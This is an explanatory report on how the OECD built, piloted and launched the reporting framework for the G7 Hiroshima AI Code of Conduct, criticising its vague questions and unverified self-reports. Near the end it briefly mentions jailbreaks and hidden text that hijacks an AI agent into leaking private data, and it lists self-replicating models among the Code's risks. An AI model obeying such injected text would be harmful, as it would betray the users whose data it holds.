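# The OECD reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct: how it was developed

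## The Code of Conduct and the decision to monitor it

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a public questionnaire in which organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe how they test, secure and govern their systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, built it at the request of the G7, a group of seven large industrialised democracies. The questions follow the G7's Code of Conduct for AI developers, a list of 11 actions published on 30 October 2023. Adopting the Code and answering the questionnaire are both voluntary, and remained so when the OECD (2026) launched a streamlined version 2.0 of the framework in May.

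### Why neither the G7 nor the OECD can bind a company

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Each year one country holds the presidency, sets the priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and organises the meetings of ministers and officials. The group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). Its decisions are not legally binding, but other countries and international organisations pay attention to them because of the members' combined economic and political weight, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*. Because the presidency changes every January, a project that lasts longer than a year needs someone else to oversee it.

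The OECD is a standing organisation with its own staff. According to its *Members and partners* page, its 38 member countries send ambassadors to a governing council, and it supplies data, analysis and standards to governments and to groups such as the G7. Its legal instruments are addressed to states. On its page about them, the OECD distinguishes Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, from Recommendations, which express a political commitment but are not binding. A company is not a member and cannot be a party to either, so a government would have to use its own law to oblige a developer to do anything.

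### What the Code asks of developers

The Code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, which began under Japan's presidency in May 2023. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the G7 leaders told ministers at the Hiroshima summit that month to set up the process through a working group. The leaders' immediate concern was generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. In September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) committed to writing a code for developers and published ten principles that it might contain.

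Those ten principles became the first ten actions of the Code, with some changes. The commitment to share information came to include incident reporting, and testing before release was extended to a system's whole life. The language on technical standards softened from "alignment with" them to adoption "where appropriate". The eleventh action, on data and intellectual property, addressed questions the ministers had left open in September.

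In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments call on developers to do the following, here in condensed form:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and throughout deployment, using both internal and independent external testing.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release, and deal with them.
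3. Publish what systems can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate, with a transparency report for each significant new release.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management, including privacy policies.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, including for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).
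7. Use watermarks or other techniques, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks and to investment in reducing them.
9. Give priority to systems that address major problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
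11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 is by far the most specific. Developers should consider how a system could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or interfere with critical infrastructure. The list also includes models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. Developers should test in secure environments and at several points in a system's life. Even so, the governments set no minimum amount of testing in the Code, no result that should stop a release and no deadline for reporting an incident. Much of the rest is qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate" and "are encouraged to".

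The Code covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), but it sets no threshold of computing power or capability for deciding which systems qualify. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it. The G7 called the text "voluntary guidance" and a "living document", and asked organisations to follow it while governments worked on more lasting rules, which could differ between jurisdictions.

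*Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, an early and fairly sympathetic review written around March 2024, judged the Code's 11 items too vague for developers to implement, or even subscribe to, without further specification. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson wrote it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, with funding from Japan's government, which had led the Hiroshima process. They wanted the G7 to turn the Code into tasks that somebody could monitor and enforce, and hoped it would do so by February 2025, in time for the EU to presume that developers who complied with the Code also complied with the codes of practice under its AI Act.

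The G7 took a more modest approach. When the OECD (2024) announced the pilot in July, it described a set of questions based on the Code's existing 11 actions. It is difficult to check whether a company has taken "appropriate" measures when nobody has defined the term, but the OECD could still ask the company what it did.

### From a promise to a request

The idea of monitoring dates from the Code itself. In its introductory paragraphs, the governments committed to develop proposals, in consultation with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, an intergovernmental initiative) and others, for monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable". They did not name a body to do the monitoring or set a date.

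The leaders of the G7 (2023) did not mention monitoring in the short statement that accompanied the Code. They called on developers to commit to the Code and asked the relevant ministers for a work plan by the end of the year. In the plan, delivered on 1 December, the digital and tech ministers of the G7 (2023) repeated the promise in nearly the same words and assigned the work to the coming year, under Italy's presidency. They also planned a website listing the organisations that had committed to the Code. At this stage the OECD was still one of several bodies that the ministers meant to consult.

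Japan handed over the G7's Digital and Tech Working Group, the officials who do the preparatory work for these ministers, to Italy at an event in Rome on 22 January 2024, according to the programme for IAI's *The G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*. The ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March and made the mandate more definite. In paragraph 53 of the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they looked forward to developing mechanisms to monitor how organisations apply the Code, "with the support of the OECD". GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had a lesser role, as two of the bodies that would inform the work.

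Annex 3 of the declaration is more specific about the task, which was to "identify, develop, and introduce appropriate tools and mechanisms" for monitoring, both to foster accountability in the development of advanced AI systems and to understand the Code's impact and effectiveness. The ministers did not yet specify a method or mention a questionnaire. They intended to present progress at the leaders' summit in June.

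Officials in the Digital and Tech Working Group then called on the OECD to identify and develop suitable monitoring mechanisms, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They did so at the request of the G7 membership and in line with the ministers' commitments at Trento. The presidency's December report on the pilot, *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), gives the same account. The task therefore passed from the leaders to the ministers, then to their working group, and then to the OECD.

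Both accounts call the ministers' text the "Trento Declaration", a name easily confused with that of another document from the same meeting. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Trento AI Declaration* is a one-page statement by participants in an event called "Hiroshima AI Process: The Way Ahead". Government representatives from Japan, Italy and Canada put their names to it, along with 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and two think-tank researchers, including Allen of CSIS. They stressed the importance of continued work with the OECD on "an implementation framework" for the Code. The statement is evidence that some large developers publicly supported the idea before a draft existed, but it is not a G7 decision, and the monitoring mandate does not come from it.

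### Why the OECD

The declaration lists the OECD among the meeting's "knowledge partners" but does not explain why the ministers chose it. Allen and Adamson wrote that the G7's lack of permanent staff makes it hard for the group to sustain such work alone, while the OECD has a strong record of building monitoring and evaluation mechanisms. They also saw a political advantage in the choice. Japan was chairing the OECD's ministerial council that year, which offered continuity with the process it had started, and the OECD's wider membership could extend the Code's reach beyond the G7. Japan was already using the council to build this wider support. On 2 May 2024, Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced there a Friends Group of 49 supporting countries and regions, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*.

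The OECD had also issued the first intergovernmental standard on AI, its 2019 AI Principles. By the time of the update described in the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed them. The G7 wrote in the Code that the actions it lists build on those principles.

The OECD had already run one questionnaire for the Hiroshima process. For its report *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Secretariat asked G7 members about the risks and opportunities of generative AI, and ministers used the report as a basis for their discussions in September 2023. Those respondents were governments that had requested the exercise themselves, whereas the companies reporting on the Code would have trade secrets to protect. GPAI, the other body that the G7 had promised to consult from the beginning, entered an integrated partnership with the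 OECD in July 2024.

### What the leaders added at Apulia

The G7 leaders met in Apulia, Italy, from 13 to 15 June 2024. In their communiqué, they welcomed their ministers' efforts, "including the development of a reporting framework for monitoring" the Code. They looked forward to a pilot, developed in cooperation with the OECD, in time for the ministers' meeting in October.

The leaders were endorsing work already under way. In its July 2024 press release, the OECD described the monitoring mechanism as "called for by G7 Leaders", which is fair shorthand but omits the ministers and officials who had specified it and passed it on. In March the ministers had spoken of "tools and mechanisms", which could have meant outside audits, interviews or a review by other governments. By June this had become a "reporting framework", in which organisations report on themselves. The leaders did not explain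 the choice in the communiqué.

Self-reporting fits the limits that the ministers accepted at Trento, where they confined the monitoring to organisations "that will commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis". The monitoring does not cover a developer that never commits to the Code, however capable its models are. The ministers gave the OECD no power to demand documents or inspect laboratories, and they set no penalty for answering poorly or not answering.

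Voluntary reporting may be tolerable for accountability, because a company that publishes a statement about its practices gives customers, journalists and regulators something to hold it to. Understanding the Code's effectiveness this way is much harder, because it requires comparing participants with organisations that stayed out, or with their own practice before they joined, to see whether the Code changes what developers do. The organisations that volunteer are also likely to be those most comfortable disclosing their practices.

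The G7 could not compel organisations to take part, so it needed to make participation attractive. At Apulia the leaders promised to work towards "a brand" to identify organisations that voluntarily take part in the reporting framework. As they worded it, the brand would show that an organisation participated, and they set no standard that its safety practices would have to meet. Governments have sometimes described the scheme as doing more than this. The French Foreign Ministry lists among the results of the summit a mechanism to "certify" AI actors that successfully apply the Code, which goes well beyond what the leaders agreed. In an entry dated 26 December 2024, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications called the framework a mechanism for checking "the status of compliance" with the Code. In its entry for the launch in February 2025, the ministry replaced "compliance" with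 "application", the word that the ministers had used at Trento.

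## The draft questionnaire and the 2024 pilot

A draft of the framework went before the OECD's Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance on 24 June 2024, according to *AI code of conduct reporting framework unveiled for companies aligned with G7* (Bertuzzi, 2024), an article for the regulatory news service MLex. The Apulia summit had ended nine days earlier, so most of the draft must have been written before the leaders endorsed the idea.

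### Who shaped the draft

The Digital and Tech Working Group oversaw the drafting, with support from the OECD Secretariat and advice from outside experts. Official descriptions of those experts differ. In its July press release, the OECD (2024) mentioned only "leading AI developers across G7 countries", while the G7 Italian Presidency referred to businesses, academia, civil society and research institutes.

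The membership of the task force is closer to the OECD's description. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* page lists 17 participating organisations, 14 of them companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. (The OECD lists Google DeepMind separately, although it belongs to Google.) The other three are the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the French national testing laboratory LNE, and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The list includes no consumer organisation, trade union or human rights group.

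Most members of the task force were therefore potential respondents to the questionnaire they were helping to write. Involving them made sense because a developer's staff know which questions they can answer, and which answers would help an attacker. Allen and Adamson of CSIS had argued in early 2024 that turning the Code into concrete tasks would require extensive input from the private sector on what was relevant and technically feasible. They suggested requests for comment, working groups and feasibility studies. A voluntary scheme also needs participants, and companies may be more willing to answer questions they have already discussed. This benefit proved limited, however. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of the 17 later submitted a report.

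The drawback is that developers benefit from questions that none of them will answer badly. Bogen and colleagues warn that companies may be reluctant to support stronger comparability if it would expose gaps between their practices and those of their peers. There were signs of this reluctance at a consultation in Tokyo in June 2025, where some participants objected to a sample ranking of reports, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). The task force member with the most obviously different outlook was SaferAI, whose work includes rating the risk management of frontier developers, according to a project description on the funding site Manifund.

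None of this is evidence that companies weakened the draft. The OECD names the members of the task force but doesn't say what each proposed, so an outside reader cannot trace any question or omission to a particular company. The Code is also vague, which could explain much of the vagueness in the questions.

### What the OECD asked

The OECD's *Pilot phase* (2024), the published text of the draft, has 53 numbered questions. They follow the Code action by action:

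| Action of the Code | Yes/no | Multiple-choice | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification, evaluation and management | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2. Monitoring after release | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3. Transparency reports | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4. Sharing information and reporting incidents | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 5. Governance policies | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 6. Security | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 7. Identifying AI-generated content | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
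| 8. Safety research | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Global challenges | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10. Technical standards | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 11. Data, privacy and intellectual property | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All actions | 25 | 2 | 26 | 53 |

Every yes/no question also had a follow-up, usually a request to elaborate. Four more unnumbered questions covered red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), independent external tests, the metrics used in quantitative evaluation and the limitations of those evaluations, bringing the total to 82 questions. After each action, the OECD also asked for links to public documents, such as safety frameworks or privacy policies, and for feedback on the questions themselves. With the closing items, a complete response ran to more than 100 fields. Participants had to fill in and submit the online form in a single session, so the OECD advised them to gather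 their answers beforehand.

Some questions, such as "What is your vulnerability management process?", are hard to answer without describing how the company works. Others, such as "Does testing take place in secure environments?", can be answered with just "Yes". There is a follow-up box for details, but in most cases it lacks the asterisk that appears beside every numbered question. If the asterisk marked a compulsory field, as it usually does on web forms, a respondent could tick "Yes" and leave the box blank. Respondents who ticked "No" were not asked to explain why. Bogen and colleagues later criticised the same "Does your organization do X?" pattern in version 1.0 because it did not draw out what companies actually do.

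The OECD's questions also had gaps. Respondents did not have to name the AI systems that their answers covered. They had to say when in a system's life they ran evaluations, but not whether a bad result had ever delayed or stopped a release. Under Action 1 they could describe their metrics. Under Action 3 they could tick a box to show that their public documentation included red-teaming results. The OECD invited them to link to any results they had published, but did not ask for unpublished ones. A company that had published none could have completed the form conscientiously, describing its procedures in detail, and still told readers little about how well they worked.

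### Where the questions overlapped

The form asked several questions more than once. Under Action 1, the OECD asked "What steps does your organization take to address risks and vulnerabilities" across the AI lifecycle. It then asked whether testing informed those steps and how the organisation worked with others to reduce risk. Answers to these questions would already have covered the Action 2 question, "Does your organization take actions to address identified risks and vulnerabilities", including in collaboration with others.

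Some topics appear more than once in the draft questionnaire. Research on safety and security comes up under both Action 1 and Action 8. Action 5 has a question about privacy policies, and Action 11 has one about how the organisation protects privacy. Even within Action 3, technical documentation and instructions for use are options in the fourth question and the main examples in the fifth. The OECD also printed the whole text of Action 1 three times, once before each of its parts.

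Much of this repetition comes from the Code. Action 1 ends with a commitment to advance safety research, which is also the subject of Action 8. In both Action 1 and Action 2, the G7 asked developers to work with other parties to deal with risks. The drafters turned the Code into questions almost clause by clause, so the form repeated its overlaps. They could not remove every overlap and still keep a separate, complete block of questions for each action.

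### How the OECD ran the pilot

The OECD tested the draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024. The Italian G7 presidency's summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), gives the start date as 9 July, but the OECD's call for participants, the ministers' October statement and the presidency's own later report all give 19 July. The earlier date is probably a slip in the original summary, because it appears in the copies hosted by both the British and Japanese governments.

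The OECD invited organisations that develop advanced AI systems to complete the survey on its website and comment on its content and structure. Twenty organisations responded. According to the G7 Italian Presidency, they ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, and included research institutes, universities and consulting firms that work on AI compliance and auditing. This group was wider than the invitation suggested, and some respondents, such as auditors, could judge whether the questions were clear but may have had no advanced model of their own to describe. The presidency did not say how many of the 20 were developers.

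The respondents came from ten countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland. None came from France or Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency and both countries had organisations on the task force. Mistral AI and LNE in France, and Leonardo and iGenius in Italy, therefore seem to have helped shape the draft without taking part in the pilot. The presidency did not name the respondents. At the launch the following year, the OECD (2025) said that some of the world's largest developers had been "instrumental" in the pilot, but did not say which.

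G7 members decided to keep the answers confidential. The G7 Italian Presidency said this encouraged candid input and spared participants from worrying that sensitive information would be disclosed. Even so, the OECD told participants on the form to leave out anything confidential or proprietary. It asked them in the last question what they thought of publishing individual responses in the next phase.

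### What the participants wanted changed

The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September, less than two weeks after the pilot closed. The public had to wait until 19 December for the detailed findings, which the Secretariat wrote and the G7 Italian Presidency published. Participants praised the draft's comprehensive coverage, its close fit with the Code and its potential as an international reporting mechanism. The G7 Italian Presidency gives no figures for this praise, only phrases such as "several organisations", but it does count the requests for improvement:

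- Fourteen of the 20 organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions and so reduce the time needed to respond.
- Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
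- Six wanted closer alignment with other voluntary schemes, such as the White House commitments of 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024.
- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their responses, and four of these were worried about the publication of confidential or commercially sensitive information.

Participants liked how closely the draft followed the Code, but this had also caused much of the repetition, which was their most common complaint. Any thorough revision would have to match the questions less closely to the Code's actions to shorten the form.

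Fewer organisations asked for definitions, but their request bears more directly on what the reports could be used for. In the second question under Action 1, the OECD asked each organisation how it defined or classified types of risk, and gave "unreasonable risks" as its example. The question is reasonable, since the answer shows which risks a company considers unreasonable, but two companies could both report that they had dealt with every unreasonable risk while meaning different things by the term. The lack of a definition of "advanced AI systems" is a more basic problem, because it leaves each organisation to decide which of its models the questions cover, or whether it should report at all.

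Participants also asked for a choice of disclosure levels, such as full publication or aggregate results only. Publishing only aggregate results would have protected companies wary of disclosure, but no one could have used those results to hold an individual company accountable. By December the G7 Italian Presidency expected responses to the operational version to be public.

### How much the trial could establish

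Fourteen of the 20 respondents independently objected to repetition, and the published draft does contain repeated questions, so the fault is real despite the small sample. The smaller counts are harder to interpret because the presidency did not break the figures down by type of respondent. Six organisations worried about how their answers would be used. They could be consultants and academics, which would make the concern minor, or they could be most of the large developers in the pilot, whose participation mattered most.

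The findings also depend on what the OECD asked for. After each action, it invited comments on matters such as how clear the questions were, how easy they were to answer, and how much time and consultation they required. At the end, it also invited comments on design, structure and comprehensiveness. It did not ask whether the answers would be useful to readers. The six published requests are mostly about making the form easier or safer to complete, and none is for harder questions, supporting evidence or outside checks. Some participants may have raised these points, but the responses are confidential, so it is impossible to know.

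The pilot was also limited because it collected private answers, whereas the operational framework would depend on public ones that rivals, customers and regulators would read. A company might write frankly about the weaknesses of its testing for the OECD's staff and then publish something much blander. The Secretariat could see whether the pilot answers were specific and comparable, but the published findings cover only participants' opinions of the questionnaire, not the quality of their answers. The pilot was useful as a usability test, but nobody could know whether the questions would produce informative public reports until companies published them.

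### The Cernobbio meeting and the work that remained

The G7's digital and tech ministers discussed the findings at their meeting in Cernobbio on 15 October 2024. In their joint statement, *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), they thanked the participants for "a truly multistakeholder effort" and said they aimed to "advance" the framework by the end of the year. This was a looser commitment than the OECD's plan, stated in its call for participants, to launch the operational version in the fourth quarter.

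The presidency's overview, which came out the same day, is more specific. In it the G7 set out four tasks for the rest of 2024, with the OECD's support:

1. Map existing AI reporting frameworks, to prevent duplication.
2. Use the mapping to find ways of streamlining the text, while keeping it aligned with the Code.
3. Design an adaptable online interface that makes data collection simpler.
4. Propose a brand to identify organisations that take part.

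The first three tasks roughly correspond to several complaints from the pilot. Most participants had objected to repetition inside the questionnaire, whereas the presidency tied the streamlining to overlaps with other schemes. None of the tasks expressly covers definitions, instructions or confidentiality. The fourth task, the brand, stems from the leaders' promise at Apulia and matches no published request from the pilot. It is the only task that the ministers repeated in their own statement. They only "noted" the overview, so the other three tasks had the status of a presidency work plan.

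In a statement for the Cernobbio meeting, Tech7 (2024), which represents the technology industry in G7 consultations, asked for the widest possible industry consultation on the next stages of the Hiroshima process. It called co-design with the global tech industry "the only way to achieve effective and beneficial AI governance". It also wanted the G7 to tailor its principles to each organisation's role in the AI supply chain, so that a company using somebody else's model would not face the same expectations as the model's developer.

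Consulting developers is sensible, but calling it "the only way" goes much too far. Companies already held 14 of the 17 places on the task force, and Tech7 did not mention civil society in its passage on the Hiroshima process. Developers can say which questions are practicable, but they are less well placed to decide what customers, researchers and the public need to learn from the answers. Tech7 also wanted a common understanding of terms such as "advanced AI systems". Nine of the pilot's participants had asked for the same thing, but the presidency had left it off its list of tasks.

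## The final questionnaire and its launch in February 2025

The G7 finished version 1.0 in 2024, as promised. On 23 December it announced that discussions had ended and the text was final, according to the Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024). It had published the pilot findings only four days earlier, and in them the OECD Secretariat described the revision as still to come. However, G7 members had known the results since September, so they had about three months to act on them.

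The presidency listed the aims as transparency, accountability, comparable information about how organisations reduce risk, and the spread of good practices. It did not include the aim of understanding the Code's effectiveness, which the ministers had put in the mandate at Trento.

### From 11 blocks to seven sections

The pilot draft had a separate block of questions for each action of the Code. For version 1.0, the drafters grouped the questions by theme and noted in each heading which actions the section draws on. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 lettered questions in seven sections. Many of these contain several questions, so the table also counts the individual questions, excluding follow-ups such as "If so, how?".

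| Section | Actions | Lettered questions | Counted singly | What organisations describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 11 | How they classify, look for and test for risks, and whether they use outside experts |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 16 | How they respond to risks; data quality, privacy, intellectual property and security |
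| 3. Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 8 | What they publish about capabilities, limits, evaluations and training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 10 | Policies, staff training, incident records and what they share with others |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 3 | How users can recognise an AI system or AI-generated content |
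| 6. Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 4 | Work on safety, provenance, and social and environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 4 | Beneficial uses, digital literacy and work with civil society |
| Total | | 39 | 56 | |

Only Action 9 still has its own section. The drafters spread Action 4, on sharing information, across four sections, and Action 10, on technical standards, across five.

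The number of numbered or lettered questions fell from 53 in the draft to 39, although the number of individual questions rose slightly. The drafters shortened the form mainly by putting several questions into one answer box. Question 2g is the most extreme example, combining all six of the draft's security questions with one from Action 2. One answer is probably quicker to write than seven, but a company can now write at length about access controls and skip the question about insider threats without leaving a visible blank.

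The wording of the questions improved more than the length of the questionnaire. In the draft, 25 questions called for a yes or no. In version 1.0 only question 1d does, on whether an organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, although others, such as whether it discloses its privacy policies, can still be answered with one word. The OECD previously asked whether testing takes place in secure environments, and now asks when it does, "if at all, and how". It also asks how testing informs the response to risks, which organisations could previously answer by ticking a box. A company could use that answer to explain whether a bad result can delay a release, although the OECD still does not ask this directly.

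The drafters also made some substantive changes. They added a question about the sources of training data, including who labels it, and another about research to reduce AI's social and environmental risks. They dropped questions on which international standards an organisation has adopted, how it complies with the law in different jurisdictions, and when in a system's life it runs evaluations. Dropping the question on evaluations is the most regrettable, because testing at several checkpoints is one of the more definite expectations in the Code.

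### What became of the pilot's requests

The OECD only partly met the most common request in the pilot, which was to merge repetitive questions. In Section 2 alone, questions 2a, 2g and 2h all ask how an organisation addresses vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins its answer to 2a by noting that other answers already cover part of it.

Participants did get more flexible formatting. OpenAI used bullet points and links throughout its answers. Each section also ends with a field for comments and supporting documents. A dummy report that the OECD (2025) posted the day before the launch has a slide presentation attached in that field.

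The OECD did much less to improve the instructions. The questionnaire has neither the word limits nor the sample answers that participants had wanted, and the dummy report doesn't show how to answer because it contains only placeholder Latin text in the answer fields. The drafters even removed some guidance. The pilot showed the text of each action above its questions, but version 1.0 gives only the action numbers. Bogen and colleagues point out that organisations also decide for themselves whether to write about particular models or the whole company.

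Nine organisations had asked for explanations of ambiguous terms, but the questionnaire has no glossary, and question 1a still uses "unreasonable risks" without defining it. Bogen and colleagues report that the OECD defines "advanced AI systems" as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition describes AI in general and would cover an email spam filter, so organisations cannot use it to determine which of their systems are advanced.

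The OECD publishes every submission in full on its website, under the organisation's name, although some participants had wanted a choice of disclosure levels. This policy answers the question six organisations had raised about how the OECD would use and share their responses. Organisations worried about trade secrets can leave confidential information out of their submissions.

It is impossible to establish how far the OECD met the request for alignment with other voluntary schemes. *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, an OECD blog post about the launch, claims that the framework aligns with "multiple risk management systems" and reduces redundant reporting. But the questionnaire does not include the map of existing frameworks that the presidency had planned, and none of its questions refers to the White House or Seoul commitments. The OECD also warns in a disclaimer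 on the platform that taking part does not amount to compliance or equivalence with other frameworks. A company that has signed several sets of commitments may be able to reuse its text, but it cannot assume that one report will satisfy them all.

The brand the G7 leaders had promised was ready on time. Its logo includes a pink cherry blossom for Japan's presidency, according to the OECD's *HAIP Brand* page. An organisation earns the brand by committing to the Code and completing the questionnaire.

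### How an organisation reports

An organisation can report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or GPAI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the legal instrument that contains the AI Principles. China met none of these conditions at the launch, so developers based there could not take part. The OECD addresses the framework to organisations "developing" advanced AI, but Bogen and colleagues found that it is also open to organisations that only deploy such systems.

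The procedure is as follows:

1. A member of staff creates an account with a name, job title and professional email address, which the OECD uses to authenticate the responses, and then registers the organisation and an "activity".
2. Colleagues can work on the answers in a Word copy of the questionnaire, but the organisation has to submit them online. Unlike in the pilot, staff can save an unfinished form and return to it later, according to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework* home page.
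3. The organisation answers every question, adds any documents or links, and confirms that the information is accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge.
4. The OECD Secretariat makes a few formal checks and publishes the report.
5. The OECD lists the organisation on the brand's web page, with its name, logo and report.
6. The organisation submits a new report within 12 months if it wants to be sure of staying on the list.

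The "activity" field could have shown readers which system a report covers. In the dummy report, it contains the name of a service, but OpenAI seems to have entered its report's title, which doesn't identify a product.

### What the OECD checks

According to the platform's rules, the Secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. The Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". These limits have been in place since the launch in February 2025, when Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, described them.

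The OECD therefore does not score answers, and its rules give it no grounds for rejecting one as vague or implausible. An incomplete form would fail the check, but a company could admit to bad practice, such as never using outside testers, and still appear under the brand. "Not applicable" evidently counts as an answer, since several organisations have published reports containing it. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish, but the rules do not specify when it would ask or how it would use the information.

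The OECD states that a listing is not an endorsement of an organisation's practices or a certificate of compliance with the Code. Customers who see only the logo may still mistake it for an endorsement or a certificate, especially because the OECD describes the brand as a commitment to "trustworthy practices".

Organisations that stop reporting face mild consequences. The OECD can choose to remove an organisation from the brand page after it has gone a year without submitting a new report, and the rules mention no other penalty. On the platform, the OECD states that organisations "must" complete the framework at least every 12 months. In its launch press release, it said only that they were "welcome to update" their reports annually, and in 2026 it was still inviting them to do so. These statements are consistent if annual reporting is a condition of keeping the brand and not a duty.

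The OECD may also remove an organisation that ignores a request for a complementary submission or turns out to be based in an ineligible jurisdiction. The remaining ground for removal, potentially the most important, is that an organisation has acted inconsistently with its report or knowingly given inaccurate information. But the Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, so it would probably depend on a journalist, a whistleblower or a court to expose the discrepancy. The rules do not say who would decide such a case or how an outsider could raise it. This makes the threat of removal weak, though outsiders can at least test the specific statements in a published report.

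### One commitment, from the Code to a published answer

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find a security flaw and report it privately. In Action 2 of the Code, the G7 encourages developers "to consider, for example," helping outsiders to find and report problems, perhaps through "bounty systems, contests, or prizes". A developer that considered a bounty and decided against it would have done what the G7 asked.

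The pilot draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), made incentive programmes for the responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities a separate question under Action 2. Organisations ticked yes or no to show whether they had such a programme, and those that ticked yes could elaborate. The answers would have given readers little information, but anyone could have counted how many organisations had a programme.

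In version 1.0 the drafters widened the question to cover "risks, incidents and vulnerabilities" and made it the last of three questions grouped under 1e. The other two are about the metrics an organisation uses to evaluate risk and about who can use its reporting channels. The heading of Section 1 does not list Action 2, so a reader using the headings to find answers about that action would look in Sections 2 and 4 and miss the answers to this question.

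OpenAI published its report on 15 April 2025. Its answer to question 1e begins with two paragraphs on metrics and their limitations. OpenAI then says that outsiders can report incidents and vulnerabilities, and links to a disclosure policy and a form for reporting unexpected model behaviour. It also says that it runs a bug bounty through the platform Bugcrowd and funds outside research through a cybersecurity grant programme.

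Readers learn from this answer that OpenAI has a bounty, where to find it and which company hosts it. These facts are useful and easy to check. But OpenAI does not say how much it pays, how many reports it receives, how quickly it fixes the problems or whether any report has led it to change a model. The links may supply some of this, but a linked page can change after the report is published.

The answer also leaves the scope of the bounty unclear. Companies treat conventional flaws, such as those that expose customers' data, differently from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025), a comparison by a non-profit that grades AI developers, reports that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for certain jailbreaks that work across many requests. Google's programme accepted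 some attacks on models, including the extraction of training data, but excluded jailbreaks. Both companies could truthfully answer yes to question 1e.

OpenAI later opened a separate bounty for AI-specific safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. This suggests that the bounty in the 2025 report was mainly for conventional security flaws, but readers could not have told this from the answer to 1e.

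OpenAI's answer was one of the more informative ones. On the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* site, Anthropic's answer refers readers to three sections of its Transparency Hub, two on evaluation methods and metrics and one on vulnerability reporting and bounties. Readers can infer that Anthropic has a bounty but must leave the OECD's site for details. Both answers were acceptable under the rules. If the OECD had asked separately what a bounty covers, what it pays and how many valid reports the company received in the past year, the answers would have been much easier to compare, and few companies could have called the information a trade secret.

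### The launch in Paris

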